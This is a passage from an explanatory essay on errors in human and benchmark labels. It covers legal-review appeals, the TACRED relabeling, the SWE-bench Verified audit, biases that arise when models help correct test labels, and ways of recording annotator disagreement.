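The main study used documents from TREC's 2009 legal task. Law students and contract lawyers had marked about 49,000 documents as relevant or irrelevant to one of seven mock requests. Teams testing search methods could appeal against these decisions. A senior lawyer for each request ruled on the 2,976 appeals and overturned the original decision in 2,652 (89%). For each request, Grossman and Cormack took up to 50 decisions that had changed from relevant to irrelevant and up to 50 that had changed the other way, about 620 in total. They judged whether each document was clearly relevant, clearly irrelevant or arguable.

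| Change made by the senior lawyer | Senior lawyer clearly right | Arguable | Senior lawyer clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| From irrelevant to relevant | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| From relevant to irrelevant | 89% | 3% | 8% |

They conclude that the first reviewer was clearly wrong in about 90% of these disagreements, the senior lawyer was wrong in 5%, and 5% were arguable.

The 5% may be too low for disagreements in general. The study left out decisions that nobody appealed, and teams had most reason to appeal obvious mistakes. It also left out appeals that the senior lawyer rejected, some of which were probably arguable. The senior lawyers had written detailed guidelines for each request, so the result may not apply to vaguer rules, such as a ban on offensive jokes.

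Grossman and Cormack both helped run the legal task, so neither was independent of the project, and Grossman had been the senior lawyer for one request. Cormack checked 100 of Grossman's rulings on that request and thought one was wrong and nine were arguable. Grossman then judged those ten documents again without seeing the earlier decisions, and repeated the original ruling on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable. These ten were the hardest of the 100, so the result doesn't mean that half of all the rulings were unreliable. Grossman gave a definite answer on eight of the nine documents Cormack had called arguable, so experts can also disagree about which cases are arguable.

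### Rewriting a rule and relabeling the cases

A new rule can make old labels wrong even where the model and the annotators agreed. Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, faced this problem when revising TACRED, a dataset of 106,264 sentences labelled by how two marked words or names are related. In nearly 10% of the sentences, the two marked terms referred to the same person (for example, "Holly" and "her"), and the guidelines were unclear about how to label them. Stoica and colleagues gave these sentences a clear category, merged categories that annotators could rarely tell apart from a single sentence, and had crowd-workers relabel the entire dataset.

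Agreement between annotators rose from a kappa of 0.54 to 0.77. Stoica and colleagues report that 23.9% of the original labels were incorrect, though some of those may have been reasonable under the old definitions. Models' scores rose by an average of 14.3 points on F1, a measure that combines missed and false answers. Merging categories also made the task easier, so the increase doesn't show exactly how much label errors had lowered the scores.

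Corrections also need to reach any copies of the data. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in older tests had carried over to newer tests built from them, sometimes into many variants of the same question.

### When the tests reject correct answers

A faulty standard can survive expert review, as it did in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each one. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, then hidden tests check the result.

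In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any faults they found.

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need | 35.5% |
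| Tests checked for features the description didn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |
| Total | 59.4% |

One problem had a rule defect because its tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the description. A programmer who solved the problem with a differently named function would fail.

OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% isn't the error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, so if the engineers were right, at least 16.4% of all 500 are faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research organisation that runs the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%. The other 362 problems could have faults too, including tests that accept wrong solutions. Auditing a model's failures is a poor way to find such tests, because a wrong solution that passes counts as a success.

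If nobody could solve the 82 faulty problems from the description alone, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. A higher score could mean that a model had seen the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a required detail from the software's release notes. Repairing the tests would not have removed this advantage, so OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a different one, SWE-bench Pro.

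### How corrections can favour the model

If developers correct labels only where a model's answer differs from the label, the model still gets credit for every answer that matches a wrong label. This is why it scored 94% instead of 89.75% in the earlier audit. Correcting labels this way can also make one model look better than another that is equally accurate.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 yes/no cases have wrong labels. Models A and B each agree with 30 of the wrong labels and make 50 other mistakes, so both are 92% accurate. Only 10 of the wrong labels have the agreement of both models. A reviewer who makes no mistakes then checks every label that A disputes and corrects the 70 that are wrong.

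| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Score on the original labels | 88% | 88% |
| Score after the corrections | 95% | 91% |

A now appears to be 4 points better than B. In a second round, A would disagree only with the 50 labels where its own answer was wrong, so the reviewer would find nothing to correct. The developer might conclude that the labels were clean, although 30 were still wrong. If the developer reviews the training labels the same way, they will keep the same kinds of mistake, and the next model may learn those mistakes and disagree with the labels even less often. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* warns against using its own method to clean tests that compare different models, because the cleaned test may favour models similar to the one used to clean it.

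*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk in its own corrections to a test in which models choose the right dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence. Eight versions of GPT-5.5 judged 4,917 examples, and three professional lexicographers reviewed the 363 labels that at least six versions disputed. The lexicographers changed 211 labels and removed 56 examples. They did not review the other 4,554 labels, which stayed the same.

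The best model scored 95.6% on the corrected test, and the top three model families were too close to separate statistically. If even 2% of the unreviewed labels were wrong, about 91 examples, or 1.9% of the test, would be mislabelled, which could easily change the order of the leading models. Philippov and colleagues point out that every correction moved a label towards an answer that at least one leading model preferred. They checked whether models from other families also gained, including one released after the selection. This check guards against a bias towards GPT-5.5, but not mistakes that all these models share.

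Using several models to find errors may help less than it seems. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), when two models both gave an answer that didn't match the label, they chose the same answer 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after the researchers shuffled the questions. Some of those matches may be correct answers to questions with wrong labels, but others are probably shared mistakes that neither model would flag.

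### Preventing the feedback loop

The most direct protection is a test set that the model did not help correct. Philippov and colleagues used leading models to relabel a training dataset, then retrained three older systems on the new labels. The systems improved by several points on tests that had not been relabeled. Improvement on tests that the same models had helped correct would have been weaker evidence.

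Reviewers must also be able to change labels that the model agrees with. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled a test that asks whether an object is in a picture, correcting mistaken yeses and noes and removing ambiguous cases. The new labels raised some models in the ranking and lowered others, and some, such as InternVL2.5-8B, fell to the bottom.

Every correction should leave a record of the old label, the new one, the reason and the rule in force at the time. Anyone can then count how many changes favoured the model, and reverse any made for a reason that turns out to be wrong. Philippov and colleagues published the choices of each of their three lexicographers, and decided in advance that at least two had to agree on a meaning. They publish any later corrections as a new version, so that old scores stay interpretable. The lexicographers didn't know which answer was the old label or a model's choice,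 but the screen highlighted the meanings that earlier annotators or models had favoured, which could have influenced them.

After each round, someone should review a new random sample of all the cases, because the reviewer has already corrected the mistakes in the old one. In the example with models A and B, a sample of 200 would contain about six of the remaining wrong labels. For the dictionary test, finding no mistakes in a random sample of 300 unreviewed labels would suggest that at most about 1% of all the unreviewed labels, or 46, were wrong.

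Undisputed cases matter because a label can be wrong even when dozens of models agree with it, as an earlier study of TACRED shows. In *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) asked trained annotators to recheck test sentences where at least half of 49 models had disagreed with the label, and the annotators changed 49.9% of the labels. They also rechecked 427 sentences where at least 39 of the models had agreed with the label, and changed 8.9%. The 8.9% isn't the error rate for all such sentences, because the study sampled up to 20 from each category, however common the category was.

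### Who decides what counts as correct?

These remedies assume that somebody has the authority to say what the right answer is. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that users' preferences should set the standard when users need to agree with a model's decisions, such as those about toxic comments or summaries. They treat disagreement about a word count as error. But people have to draw on their own experience and beliefs to judge whether a remark is sexist, so Kraus and Kroll treat disagreement about that as information.

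Strict rules can also produce agreement on something that nobody meant to measure. In one study of television violence, researchers pushed so hard for agreement among annotators that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. So agreement after a rule change shows that people can apply the new rule consistently, but not that the rule is good.

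The opposing view is that a stated rule, or the interests of the people a decision affects, can show that annotators are wrong. The safety annotators who judged the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply were answering a different question, however sincere their views. If most members of a forum enjoy jokes about a disabled member, their votes don't show that the jokes are harmless. In the knee X-ray example, patients' reports of pain revealed something that the standard grades had missed.

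The two views conflict less when a project separates choosing a rule from applying it. A community's preferences are a good reason to adopt or change a rule about taste. But once a platform has published a rule, users can reasonably expect the platform to apply it, and an annotator who dislikes the rule should say so instead of quietly applying a different one. Kraus and Kroll's argument also gives authority to the users, so paid annotators have that authority only if they represent those users.

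The harder conflict is over whose interests the rule should protect. More labels can show how many people object to a joke and who they are, but not how to weigh the target's distress against other people's freedom to tell the joke. The platform has to make that choice and take responsibility for it, rather than leave it to the model by default.

### Labels that keep the disagreement

Instead of storing one answer for a disputed case, a project can store the share of people who gave each answer. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains model judges to predict these shares. It uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If *p* is the share of people who gave an answer and *q* is the model's predicted share, the divergence is

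sum over all answers of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

Suppose 60% of people call a comment abusive. A model that predicts 60% has a divergence of 0, and one that predicts 95% has a divergence of about 0.56. Both models would be right if scored against the majority's label.

*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) points out that model judges can match the combined human label well but fail to capture how much people disagree. It tries to correct this by adjusting a judge's internal activations without retraining it. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites earlier work that found language models generally struggle to predict human disagreement. For now, a project that needs to know how opinions are split should collect judgments from people.

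Recording the spread of answers also requires asking enough people. Even with 20 people, the measured share will typically be off by about 11 percentage points if the true share is 60%. Accidental errors can look like disagreement, so reviewers should correct them before recording the spread. The record should also show which groups gave which answers, because an even split could mean that the people a comment targets are themselves divided, or that nearly all of them object and nearly everyone else doesn't.

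The platform must still decide whether to remove the comment. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the concerns of underrepresented groups to the majority's rules, so the system also flags content that only one group considers harmful. This would protect people whom a majority vote ignores. But adding concerns can only make the rules stricter, so the platform would also remove more comments that most people, including some members of that group, consider harmless.
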